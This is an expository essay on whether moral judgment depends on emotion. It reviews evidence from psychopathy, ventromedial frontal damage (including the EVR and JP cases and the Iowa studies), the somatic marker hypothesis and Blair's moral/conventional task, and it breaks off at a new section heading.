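# Does moral judgment need emotion? The evidence from psychopathy, frontal brain damage, alexithymia and autism

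## What it would mean for moral judgment to need emotion

Moral judgment is the mental act of judging something morally right or wrong. It usually comes with feelings, such as anger at whoever did the thing, pity for whoever suffered it, or guilt if we did it ourselves. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether the judgment depends on the feeling or only occurs alongside it. Starting in the 1990s, psychologists added a new kind of evidence by studying people who seem to lack some of these emotions, either from early in life or after a brain injury.

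Suppose Anna and Ben see a man press a dog's paw against a hot stove for fun. Both say it was wrong. Anna is shaking with anger. Ben feels nothing toward the man or the dog, but he will still call the act wrong tomorrow. Ben may lack only a reaction that normally follows the judgment, in which case he judges as well as Anna does. Or he may lack part of the judgment itself, so that when he says "wrong" he is only reporting what other people condemn. It could also matter whether Ben was always like this. If he felt as Anna does until he was forty, he may be relying on what he learned from feelings he no longer has.

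An experimenter can observe only the moral verdict that Ben's judgment produces, and needs a way to tell that verdict from plain dislike. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, suggest as a rule of thumb that a moral judgment nearly always comes with the belief that someone deserves reward or punishment, even if the punishment is only gossip. People who think smoking is immoral, unlike those who just prefer not to smoke, also think that it is acceptable to reproach smokers and that the state should tax cigarettes heavily.

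Sentimentalists think moral judgment depends on emotion. The most famous of them is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Hume held that approval of a character comes from, and perhaps consists in, a special pleasure we take in it once we set our own interests aside. Rationalists think moral judgment depends on reason and can do without emotion. Much of rationalism draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that the moral law binds every rational being, whatever that being feels. Kauppinen explains in *Sentimentalism* (2012) that sentimentalists see no need to look for such a law because they take human reactions to be what is fundamental in ethics.

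The sentimentalist and rationalist positions are closer than they sound. Hume accepted that a good deal of reasoning often has to come before the sentiment, and rationalists accept that emotions draw attention to things worth reasoning about. May (2018) defends rationalism in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* and counts any inference from beliefs to a new belief as reasoning, even if it is fast and unconscious. On that definition, a quick judgment is not evidence of emotion. May also points out that some theories build judgments into emotions. If anger includes the thought that somebody did an unjustified harm, a rationalist can agree that anger bears on judging the harm. Sentimentalism is a distinct thesis only if the feeling contributes something to the judgment that the thought does not.

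### Three claims about emotion

Moral judgment could "depend on" emotion in at least three senses. The constitutive claim is that judging an act wrong is, at least in part, feeling an emotion toward it or being disposed to feel one. The difference between feeling and being disposed to feel matters a lot here. The review *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* takes sentimentalism to be the thesis that nobody can form a sincere moral judgment unless an emotion is present. This is hard to believe, because a tired historian can judge that the slave trade was wrong without feeling any emotion at the time.

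If moral judgment requires only a disposition to feel emotion, the historian counts as judging, because she would feel anger or guilt in the right circumstances. But a disposition needs a basis, as the brittleness of a glass depends on its structure. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that emotion is the basis of the dispositions to act that come with moral thought. The argument assumes motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it.

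The causal claim is that emotions help produce moral judgments at the time people make them. In its weaker form, an emotion might make an act that already seems wrong seem worse; in its stronger form, it might make a morally neutral act seem wrong. Avramova and Inbar find very little evidence for the stronger effect. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, complains that psychologists seldom distinguish this kind of influence from the constitutive claim. She adds that an emotion that occurs at about the same time as a judgment may have no effect on it. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, think the emotion often follows the judgment.

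The developmental claim is that people need emotions to acquire the capacity for moral judgment, though perhaps not to use it later. The philosopher Shaun Nichols holds a similar theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we see a rule against hurting people as moral rather than merely conventional because we independently recoil from suffering. But someone need not feel anything each time they apply the rule.

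These claims make different predictions about Ben, and the predictions depend on his history.

| Claim | If he never had the emotion | If he lost it as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive, present feeling | He makes no real moral judgments and at most repeats other people's verdicts | He stops judging when the feeling stops, even if the words continue |
| Constitutive, disposition | He makes no real moral judgments | He stops judging only if the disposition went along with the feeling |
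| Causal | He gives unusual verdicts wherever emotion normally tips the balance | He starts to give unusual verdicts after the loss |
| Developmental | He never properly learns to judge right and wrong | He judges as before |

People who lost the emotion as adults are far more useful for choosing between the claims than people who never had it, because every claim predicts some sort of trouble for those who never had it. May makes this point about psychopathy, which is a developmental disorder. Even if psychopaths clearly failed at moral judgment, that would show at most that people need emotion to acquire the capacity for it.

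The constitutive claim is also harder to refute than the table suggests. If Ben gives the normal verdict on every question, a defender of the claim can reply that he is only reporting, not judging. That reply needs evidence independent of the theory, for instance that Ben's verdicts never move him to act, or that he cannot tell a cruelty from a breach of etiquette.

Some sentimentalists argue for the constitutive claim from three premises, which Eggers (2022) sets out in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*: emotions are necessary for moral judgment, they are sufficient for it, and if they are both, they constitute it. Clinical cases bear mainly on the first premise, which would be refuted by one person who truly lacked the emotion and still truly made a moral judgment. The third premise seems doubtful whatever the cases show, because two things can always occur together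 without one constituting the other, as smoke and the sound of a perfect smoke alarm would.

### What a dissociation can show

Researchers who study brain damage look for dissociations, in which a person fails at one kind of task but does another normally. In an invented example, Ruth no longer feels guilt or pity after a head injury. She takes two tests of 20 items each. In one she judges whether the conduct in short stories is wrong or acceptable, and in the other she solves logic puzzles. Healthy adults score between 17 and 20 on both. Ruth scores 9 on the stories and 18 on the puzzles.

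If a patient does worse on moral stories than on logic problems, the stories might just be harder, so that a mild, general loss shows up there first. The result alone therefore doesn't show that moral judgment needs something that logic does not. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, nobody should infer that the brain has two reading systems.

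Another patient, Paul, has a different injury and scores 18 on the stories and 9 on the puzzles. Together, Ruth's and Paul's results form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients' results, because if the stories were just harder, Paul should have done worse on them too.

Each patient has to outscore the other on one of the tests. Suppose Ruth had scored 12 on the stories and 18 on the puzzles, and Paul 8 and 3. Ruth would still do better on the puzzles and Paul on the stories, but Ruth would outscore Paul on both. A single system, lightly damaged in Ruth and heavily damaged in Paul, could produce all four scores, provided that puzzle-solving holds up under light damage and collapses under heavier damage.

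Real cases of this kind have greatly changed psychologists' views. In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, everything passed through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted the model: after surgery he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. Shallice's first response on hearing about KF was that this was theoretically impossible. According to Davies, such pairs of cases support separate systems as the best available explanation, but do not prove that the systems are separate.

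Ruth and Paul's cases show that the stories and the puzzles draw on partly different capacities, but not that the capacity Ruth is missing is emotion. To argue that it is, a sentimentalist has to point out that her feelings and her moral score declined together. Davies notes that such associations are weak evidence, since one injury can easily damage two neighbouring but unrelated systems. A rationalist would want to find a patient who has lost the emotion and still scores 18 on the stories.

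### The four groups

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of people, and much of it depends on a distinction between two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is having a feeling in response to theirs. Patil and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, divide affective empathy into concern for the other person, which motivates people to prevent harm, and distress for oneself, which motivates them to get away.

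Psychopathy is a personality construct marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which an interviewer rates 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40 in North America and 25 in many European countries, according to Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan in *Psychopathy* (2018). In the standard picture, which *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* repeats, psychopaths lack affective empathy but keep cognitive empathy. They also seem to lack guilt.

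Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region above the eye sockets, tend to keep their intelligence, memory and language. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) note in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* that these patients recognise emotions in faces and voices poorly and have weaker bodily reactions to pictures of people in pain. But they do not seem to avoid empathy. Scheffer and colleagues gave 13 of them 40 choices between attending to a refugee child's feelings and describing the child's appearance. The vmPFC patients chose the feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy people. With groups this small, these results rule out only a large aversion to empathy.

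Age at the time of damage seems to matter, as the developmental claim predicts. According to the review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, early damage does less harm to general intellect but more to social and moral reasoning. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that this may be because people injured later can draw on experience they gained while the region still worked.

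People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, but this does not mean they have none.

On the standard picture, autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but have intact affective empathy, the reverse of psychopaths. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, and *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) cites research that attributes the emotional difficulties in autism to this alexithymia.

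### How the inference can fail

An argument from any of these groups to a conclusion about emotion can go wrong in four ways. First, the emotion may not really be absent. Only four of the 20 PCL-R items make up its affective part (lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, callousness or lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility). They are worth 8 of the 40 points, so a man could score zero on all four and still reach 32. Such a lopsided profile is unlikely, but Jurjako and colleagues note that people can score high on the interpersonal and affective half of the checklist and low on the antisocial half, or the other way round. Second, a person may be capable of the emotion but not feel it spontaneously. Scheffer and colleagues cite work in which psychopathic offenders showed no spontaneous empathy but did show it when experimenters encouraged them. If someone like that makes a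 normal moral judgment, it isn't evidence that moral judgment can do without emotion.

A more serious problem for sentimentalists is that these conditions also impair capacities other than emotion. The vmPFC contributes to planning, taking other people's perspectives and weighing outcomes. A patient's odd verdict might therefore come, as Avramova and Inbar suggest, from a failure to see that others would find it inappropriate. The same problem applies to psychopaths. May describes them as impulsive, easily distracted, deluded about their own importance and slow to learn from punishment, all of which could impair their moral reasoning even if they felt guilt normally.

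People can also give the same answer on a test of moral judgment for different reasons. A prisoner who condemns every act on a list may do so to look reformed. In a sacrificial dilemma, an imagined case in which harming one person would save several, someone may choose the sacrifice because they care a great deal about the several or because they don't care at all about the one.

Finally, a person may reach the normal answer in a different way, which Davies calls a compensatory strategy. A colour-blind driver stops at a red light because the top lamp is lit. He would pass any ordinary test of when to stop, but his success wouldn't show that other drivers ignore colour. Ben may have memorised which acts people condemn. If that counts as judging, his case refutes the claim that nobody can judge without emotion, but everyone else could still rely on emotion to judge. To find out whether he is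 using a memorised list, an experimenter would need to give him unfamiliar cases, just as a traffic light mounted on its side would test whether the driver relies on the lamp's position.

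## Clinical cases of people who know moral rules and break them, from 1941

Doctors described people who seemed to know moral rules without caring about them long before psychologists tested anyone. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, the French psychiatrist Philippe Pinel gave the first clinical description in the early nineteenth century. His patients had no remorse or restraint, and he called their condition "insanity without delirium". In 1835 the English physician James Prichard popularized the term "moral insanity", though he may have used "moral" to mean everything in the mind apart from the intellect, such as temper and feeling, rather than in today's sense. Doctors were still arguing about the term in 1882, when Workman, in *Moral Insanity*, told the Toronto Medical Society that perhaps no other diagnosis had provoked keener criticism from specialists.

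The modern idea of the psychopath comes from *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. About an eighth of his patients at a state hospital in Georgia fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*. They chatted pleasantly, passed their mental examinations and saw nothing wrong with themselves, but their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. Cleckley described 15 of them in detail and drew up 16 criteria for psychopathy. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* lists extreme egocentricity, an inability to love, deceitfulness and a lack of remorse or shame among the central traits.

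Cleckley thought that psychopaths use words without their usual meaning, which he called semantic dementia. A psychopath can say he is sorry at the right moment and in the right tone, much as someone can recite a Latin prayer without knowing Latin. If that is correct, a psychopath who calls stealing wrong is only repeating what other people say. But someone can understand what "I promise" means and still break his promises, so bad conduct alone doesn't show that a psychopath fails to understand moral words. Later researchers looked for more direct evidence. *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate* cites work by Williamson and colleagues in which psychopaths made poor use of the emotional tone of words. That fits Cleckley's idea, but it is weak evidence that psychopaths don't know what "wrong" means.

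Two psychiatrists could disagree about who fit Cleckley's description. Hare's checklist, the PCL-R, turned that description into a score, which a rater bases on a long interview and the person's case history. The score counts lack of remorse and empathy, and also conduct such as juvenile delinquency or breaking the conditions of release from prison.

This scoring method guarantees some of what people say about psychopaths. Raters give points for lacking remorse and for breaking rules, so high scorers tend to do both. Whether they really lack empathy is disputed. Knowledge of moral rules is not on the list, so researchers had to test it separately.

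### Early tests of psychopaths' reasoning

When Simon and colleagues tested psychopaths' judgment in 1951, the results depended on the answer format. This is a general problem with such tests, because a person can pick the best answer from a list just by recognising it, but has to think of it when the question is open.

Much of the later work used a measure from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who believed that moral reasoning develops in stages. In his best-known story, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The interviewer asks whether he should steal it and why, and scores only the reasons. Someone who says that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison is reasoning at the preconventional level, where people think about punishment and their own interests. At the conventional level, they look to authority or to other people's intentions. At the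 postconventional level, which most people never reach, they appeal to general principles such as human rights. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, point out that a postconventional reasoner could give either answer. She might say that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than a law, or that he shouldn't because theft undermines laws that everyone depends on.

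In 1977, Link and colleagues found that the psychopaths they studied scored significantly higher than non-psychopaths on Kohlberg's interview. If psychopaths care mostly about themselves, they should instead get stuck at the preconventional level. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) also list a 1988 study by Lee and Prentice among the early work that found no deficit. Later results conflict. When Marshall and colleagues pooled the research, they found a correlation of only 0.10 between psychopathy and abnormal moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores.

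Cleckley could have accepted all of this. On his theory, psychopaths are good at talking, and people score well on Kohlberg's interview if they can produce a high-minded justification, whether or not they would ever act on it. Link and colleagues did their study well before Hare published the PCL-R in 1991, so their psychopaths may differ from the ones in later research. The results do count against the simpler idea that psychopaths behave badly because they can't follow a moral argument.

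### EVR and the somatic marker hypothesis

Unlike a psychopath, the patient known as EVR changed as an adult. He was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged his vmPFC on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then became too unreliable and disorganised to keep his job. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt, his long marriage ended, he was briefly involved with a disreputable partner, and he finally had to move in with his parents. He still did as well as other people or better on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

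Eslinger and Damasio, who described EVR in 1985, called his condition "acquired sociopathy". The name is a bit misleading, since EVR harmed himself more than anyone else.

Saver and Damasio found in 1991 that the operation had not wiped out EVR's knowledge of how to behave. When they put social problems to him in words, he could still retrieve that knowledge and reason with it. He may not be typical, though. Schneider and Koenigs cite a 2017 study in which vmPFC patients thought of fewer workable solutions than other people to open-ended problems, such as what to do about an angry friend at a party.

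EVR's doctors therefore looked to his emotions for another explanation of his behaviour. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly with emotion. Patients with vmPFC damage responded much less to emotionally charged pictures than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere. The vmPFC patients responded normally to a loud noise, so their sweat glands and basic reflexes were working, and only their response to what the pictures meant was reduced.

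Damasio and colleagues explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose Clara once lent money to a charming acquaintance who never repaid her. When she realized the money was gone, she felt sick, and her brain linked that kind of situation to that bodily state. Years later, another charming acquaintance asks for a loan. As Clara imagines saying yes, some of the sick feeling returns. This returning bodily state is the somatic marker. It draws her attention to what could go wrong, so that she can deliberately refuse. It also weakens her impulse to agree, without her noticing.

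If Clara's vmPFC were damaged, the sick feeling would not come back. She would remember the first loan and could explain why a second was a bad idea, but she would have no bodily warning to counter the immediate pleasure of saying yes.

Bechara and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game. Each card from two of the four decks wins $100, and each card from the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses are larger in the $100 decks, so players lose $250 overall for every ten cards they take from them, and gain $250 for every ten from the $50 decks. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, and their skin conductance began to rise just before they chose a card from a $100 deck. The vmPFC patients showed no such rise and kept choosing the $100 decks.

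Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), concluded that feeling is "an integral component of the machinery of reason". But it isn't clear how much feeling these patients have lost. Schneider and Koenigs describe one study in which vmPFC patients reported normal feelings when experimenters put them in various moods and, in general, more negative emotion than other people. The patients felt less regret than healthy people in one gambling study, but a normal amount in another. The difference may depend on how far the damage extended into neighbouring tissue. Bechara and Damasio later proposed that the vmPFC is needed for emotional responses to events a person anticipates, but not to events that are happening now.

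The hypothesis is also not directly about moral judgment. The card game involves no moral choices, and the hypothesis explains how someone can decide badly while knowing better. EVR apparently did know better, as the developmental claim predicts for a person who loses the relevant emotion as an adult. This is harder to explain if a moral judgment includes a present feeling than if it requires only a disposition to feel, because EVR might have kept some disposition to feel guilt or anger that nobody tested. However, adults with vmPFC damage do give unusual answers to some sacrificial dilemmas.

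### Injury in childhood and injury in adulthood

The developmental claim predicts worse moral judgment after early damage than after late damage. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults with very early frontal damage. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a 23-year-old man who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes, and their siblings turned out well.

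The woman seemed fine until she was three, when her parents noticed that punishment made almost no difference to her. She later stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and attacked people. The man lied without obvious motive, ran up large debts and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed any guilt. The researchers had seen more than 25 patients who had suffered similar damage as adults, and they generally didn't steal or assault anyone.

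The difference also showed up in tests. Both young adults had normal intelligence, but on Kohlberg's measure they reasoned at the preconventional level, mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. They also thought of few ways to resolve conflicts between people. Patients injured as adults can usually recall this kind of social knowledge when an experimenter asks for it. In the card game, the two did as badly as patients injured as adults and, like them, showed no skin response before a bad choice. Age at injury therefore affected moral reasoning much more than bodily responses.

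After these two cases, another Iowa team, led by Taber-Thomas and Asp, published a larger comparison in 2014. *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (Ulu, 2014) reports that it included eight patients who had vmPFC damage by the age of 16, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with vmPFC damage from adulthood and 12 healthy people. They answered yes or no to questions about 50 imagined situations, each of the form "Would you do this in order to get that?"

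In the self-serving scenarios, the person would gain by breaking a moral rule, such as by lying on a CV or pushing an annoying boss off a building. According to the University of Iowa's announcement, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral...* (2014), patients injured early said yes to such acts significantly more often than every other group. Those injured before the age of five said yes most often, followed by those injured at school age. Patients injured as adults and healthy people rarely said yes. The researchers also went back to data on prisoners and found that psychopathic prisoners accepted self-serving acts more often than other prisoners did.

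The patients injured early answered normally when the question had no moral content, and also when a minor wrong, such as a lie, would protect other people from harm. Researchers at the University of Iowa think the second result suggests that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but go wrong when they weigh it against their own. That may be so, but someone who didn't mind lying would give the same answer.

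These results favour the developmental claim over the claim that people need the emotion each time they judge. If the vmPFC had to supply a feeling whenever someone considers pushing the boss off a building, the patients injured as adults should have said yes too. They said no, presumably because they had learned the rule while the region still worked. The Iowa researchers suggest that a child who grabs a toy sees the other child's reaction, perhaps gets a scolding, and comes to find such acts unpleasant. On this account, a child without a working vmPFC doesn't retain the lesson.

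One reason for caution is that "Would you?" and "Is it wrong?" are different questions. A patient who says he would lie on his CV may think lying is wrong and be honest about what he would do. Kohlberg's interview does cover what is right, but only two patients with early damage took it in the 1999 study.

The groups are also so small that one or two unusual people could change an average, and the injuries vary a lot. In the 1999 study, the woman had damage on both sides of the brain, while the man had damage only on the right, and it spread well beyond the vmPFC. Early and late injuries may also differ in more than age. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain may need a working vmPFC to develop normally. If so, the same small injury would cause a larger problem in a child than in an adult.

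Even if early vmPFC damage does stop people from learning morality, it might do so by impairing their ability to learn from consequences rather than their emotions. The woman in the 1999 study ignored punishment from the age of three, and adults with vmPFC damage also have trouble learning. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* reports on 28 such adults, a large group for this kind of research, who were less accurate than healthy people and patients with other injuries when learning to win rewards for someone else. A child with this problem might have trouble learning moral rules no matter how much pity she felt.

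The older case of JP doesn't fit the pattern. Born in Kentucky in 1912, he had massive damage to both frontal lobes, probably from bleeding around the time of birth. In *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022) pieced together his life from old records and films. He had exquisite manners but no friends. He stole cars, drove them in whatever direction they were facing until the petrol ran out, and then phoned his parents to collect him. On a dinner date, he took the woman's purse while she was in the restroom and went to Alabama.

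Yet Ackerly and Benton, the doctors who first described JP in 1948, thought he had an excellent sense of right and wrong in the abstract. This was a clinical impression, not a test result, and JP was a fluent talker who could easily have fooled people. If they were right, a child with severe frontal damage from birth can learn what is right and wrong and still grow up unable to live by it.

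## Blair's tests of whether psychopaths tell moral from conventional wrongs, 1995 to 1997

JP's doctors had only their impression that he knew right from wrong. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair formally tested whether psychopathic offenders knew this. His test came from research on small children, and it shows whether people treat hitting someone as a different kind of wrong from breaking a school rule.

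### Turiel's moral/conventional task

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the moral/conventional task in the 1970s because he disagreed with his teacher, Kohlberg, about how young children judge right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg believed that children under about six call an act wrong only because they expect someone to punish it. Turiel thought that even young children see some acts as wrong whatever the rules are.

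Blair took two features of moral judgments from philosophers. First, they don't depend on authority, so pushing a child off a swing is still wrong if the head teacher says there is no rule against it. Second, they hold in other places, so doing so at a school abroad is also wrong. Chewing gum in class breaks a convention, and is wrong only where a rule forbids it.

Most children can tell moral from conventional wrongs by their fourth birthday, even for acts they have never heard of, and they seem to go by whether there is a victim. *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, by Blair, Marsh and colleagues, describes a 1985 experiment in which Judith Smetana told children that someone had "done dool", a made-up term. Children treated doing dool as a moral wrong if it made another child cry, but as a breach of convention if it only got the culprit a telling-off from the teacher.

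Blair used eight short stories set in a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional stories, two children talk in class, a boy wears a skirt, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, reused these stories and set out the questions and the scoring. Suppose a man called Martin gives these answers to two of the stories:

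| Question | A child hits another child | Two children talk in class |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do it? | No (1 point) | No (1 point) |
| How bad is it, from 1 to 10? | 9 | 3 |
| Why is it bad? | It hurts the other child (victim's welfare) | You aren't supposed to do that (social norms) |
| Would it be OK if the teacher said anybody can do it? | No (1 point) | Yes (0 points) |

The first question reveals little about Martin, because he disapproves of both acts. The seriousness ratings help more but aren't conclusive, since people think some breaches of convention are worse than some moral wrongs. The question about the teacher matters most. If Martin answers the other six stories the same way, he scores 4 out of 4 on that question for the moral stories and 0 out of 4 for the conventional ones. This 4-point gap shows that he makes the distinction as clearly as the test allows.

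A person can fail to make the distinction in two opposite ways. Someone who thinks the teacher can permit anything, even hitting, scores 0 on both kinds of story, while someone who thinks the teacher can permit nothing, not even talking, scores 4 on both. The gap between the two scores is zero in either case.

### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair expected psychopaths to fail the task because of his theory of how children come to see harm as wrong. In some social animals, an attacker stops when its opponent signals submission. Blair proposed that humans have a similar reflex, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. In his account, a sad or frightened face sets it off, whether or not anyone is being violent. The observer becomes physically aroused and more attentive, and usually freezes.

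Suppose three-year-old Lucy hits her brother to get a toy. His crying makes her stop and feel bad. After this happens several times, just thinking about hitting him brings back some of the bad feeling. According to Blair, this is how hitting comes to seem wrong in itself. The process resembles Damasio's somatic markers, except that Lucy learns from her brother's distress rather than her own loss.

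Parents' punishments could in principle teach the same lesson, but Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that they do it badly. A smack seldom comes at the moment of the offence, and it comes only if a parent is around, whereas the victim's distress is there nearly every time. The child may therefore learn to fear the parent rather than to dislike hitting.

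If Lucy had been born without the mechanism, she would have to learn about hitting the way other children learn about talking in class, as something adults forbid. Her answers might look normal while the rule was in force. But if the teacher said that anybody could hit, she would have no reason left to call it wrong. Blair's theory therefore predicts that psychopaths will fail to distinguish stories about moral wrongs from stories about conventional ones, especially when asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

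This is mainly a developmental claim, since the feeling teaches the child what is wrong. It may also be a causal claim, because just thinking of a harmful act is supposed to keep producing the feeling.

Blair had some independent evidence that psychopaths lack the reflex. They show weaker bodily responses to sad and fearful faces, and psychopathic children have trouble recognising those expressions. He also cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, in which positive parenting that encourages empathy made antisocial behaviour less likely in most children, but not in those with the emotional problems typical of psychopathy. This suggests that something stops these children from learning what others learn from such parenting, though it needn't be a missing response to distress.

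The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the mechanism can't explain why people judge an act wrong rather than merely bad. The faces of earthquake survivors should trigger it just as the face of a child who has been hit does, yet nobody thinks the earthquake did anything wrong. Nichols also objected that the theory left out conventions. Blair and colleagues later added a second system for conventions, which anticipates other people's anger. On this account, talking in class seems wrong because the teacher would be angry, and it stops seeming wrong once she allows it.

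### The three studies

In his first study, published in 1995, Blair tested 20 offenders of normal intelligence charged with murder or manslaughter, ten of whom were psychopaths. Comparing them with other offenders was sensible, because a comparison with students or office workers might have shown only that violent offenders, or people who have been locked up, think differently about rules.

The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths responded to the moral and conventional stories in the same way, as Blair had predicted. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

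The psychopaths failed the test by treating conventional wrongs, such as talking in class, like moral wrongs, such as hitting. As Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that no transgression is acceptable, no matter who permits it. If they saw hitting as just another thing the school forbids, they should have said that it is fine once the teacher allows it.

Blair's theory doesn't by itself explain why the psychopaths objected to talking in class even when the teacher allowed it. A missing response to distress could explain why someone has no special objection to hitting, but it gives no reason to object to talking. The result is even stranger under the later account of conventions. If psychopaths can still anticipate anger, they should see that a teacher who has given permission won't be angry, and so they should accept both hitting and talking.

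Blair, Jones, Clark and Smith published a second study in the same year, with 40 adults. Again the psychopaths distinguished less sharply than the controls between moral and conventional wrongs. Both studies were small, and the first had only ten psychopaths.

In a 1997 study of 32 children, Blair compared those who had psychopathic tendencies with those who had other emotional and behavioural problems. This time the two groups gave similar answers about whether the acts in the stories were permissible and how serious they were, as long as the normal rules applied. But when the children had to imagine that the rule was gone, those with psychopathic tendencies distinguished less between the moral and conventional stories than the other children did.

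This fits the theory quite well, because removing the rule should expose a child who has learned only the rule. The children's explanations fit it less well. Dolan and Fullam note that the two groups mentioned victims' welfare about equally often. Blair and two colleagues did find a difference in a larger sample in 2001, but only when the rules had been removed, so the 1997 study may have been too small to detect it.

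### Did the prisoners want to look reformed?

Blair attributed the unexpected direction of the result to the men being locked up. They had reason to think that looking reformed would help them get out early, so they made a show of respecting every rule. On this view, the psychopaths really saw all the rules as conventional but exaggerated how strictly they would keep them.

The desire for release can't be the whole explanation, because the controls were also offenders and presumably wanted to get out just as much, yet they said that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Perhaps the psychopaths were more willing to fake their answers, since manipulation is one of the traits that define psychopathy.

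If the psychopaths were trying to make a good impression, though, they chose odd answers. A man who understood the distinction and wanted to seem decent could have answered as Martin did, condemning hitting whatever the teacher said but accepting talking when the teacher allowed it. Insisting that children mustn't talk even with the teacher's permission makes a person look rigid rather than decent. So the psychopaths may have condemned too much because they couldn't tell which rules a decent person would be relaxed about. This is the best argument that strategic answers still reveal a lack of understanding, and Blair's interpretation needs an argument like it.

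The argument assumes that the men were trying to look like ordinary decent people, but they may have been trying to give the safest answer. Suppose a probation officer asks a convicted shoplifter whether it is all right to take a biscuit from a tray of free samples, and he says that he never takes anything from shops. He knows what a free sample is, but he also knows that being too strict will not get him into trouble. A prisoner who hears eight questions about rule-breaking could reason the same way and answer "no" every time, and his answers would then hide what he understands.

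Both men would score 4 and 4 on the question about the teacher, so we can't tell from those scores which of them Blair was testing. Levy mentions a third possibility, that psychopaths see all rules as moral. That fits the scores best, but it is hard to believe of people who earn points on the psychopathy checklist partly for breaking rules.

The men's explanations are better evidence for Blair. Someone who wants to look reformed has good reason to talk about the victim, and can easily say that hitting hurts. But the psychopaths mentioned the victim less often than the controls did, which is easier to explain by a lack of concern for victims than by a wish to look reformed. Still, a man may fail to mention the victim because something else came to mind first. He might readily agree, if asked, that hitting is bad because it hurts.

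The results from children also help a little. Children had no sentence to shorten, so the hope of early release can't explain why those with psychopathic tendencies distinguished less between moral and conventional wrongs. Children may want to please an adult who asks them about school rules, but that applies to both groups. To settle the question for adults, an experimenter would have to remove the advantage of condemning everything, and later researchers changed the task's format to do that.

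An experimenter could also ask about good acts. A moral good act benefits someone, such as comforting a crying child, while a conventional one only follows a custom, such as wearing a tie to a wedding. A man who wants to look law-abiding has a reason to condemn every offence on a list, but much less reason to pretend that wearing a tie matters as much as comforting a child. If psychopaths separated the two kinds of good act as clearly as other prisoners did, they would have to recognise some difference between morality and convention.

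Even that result wouldn't refute Blair's theory. The violence inhibition mechanism makes people averse to acts that cause distress. Comforting a child causes none, so someone without the mechanism could learn in some other way that comforting is good.

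## The first philosophical arguments from psychopaths and frontal patients, 2002 to 2008

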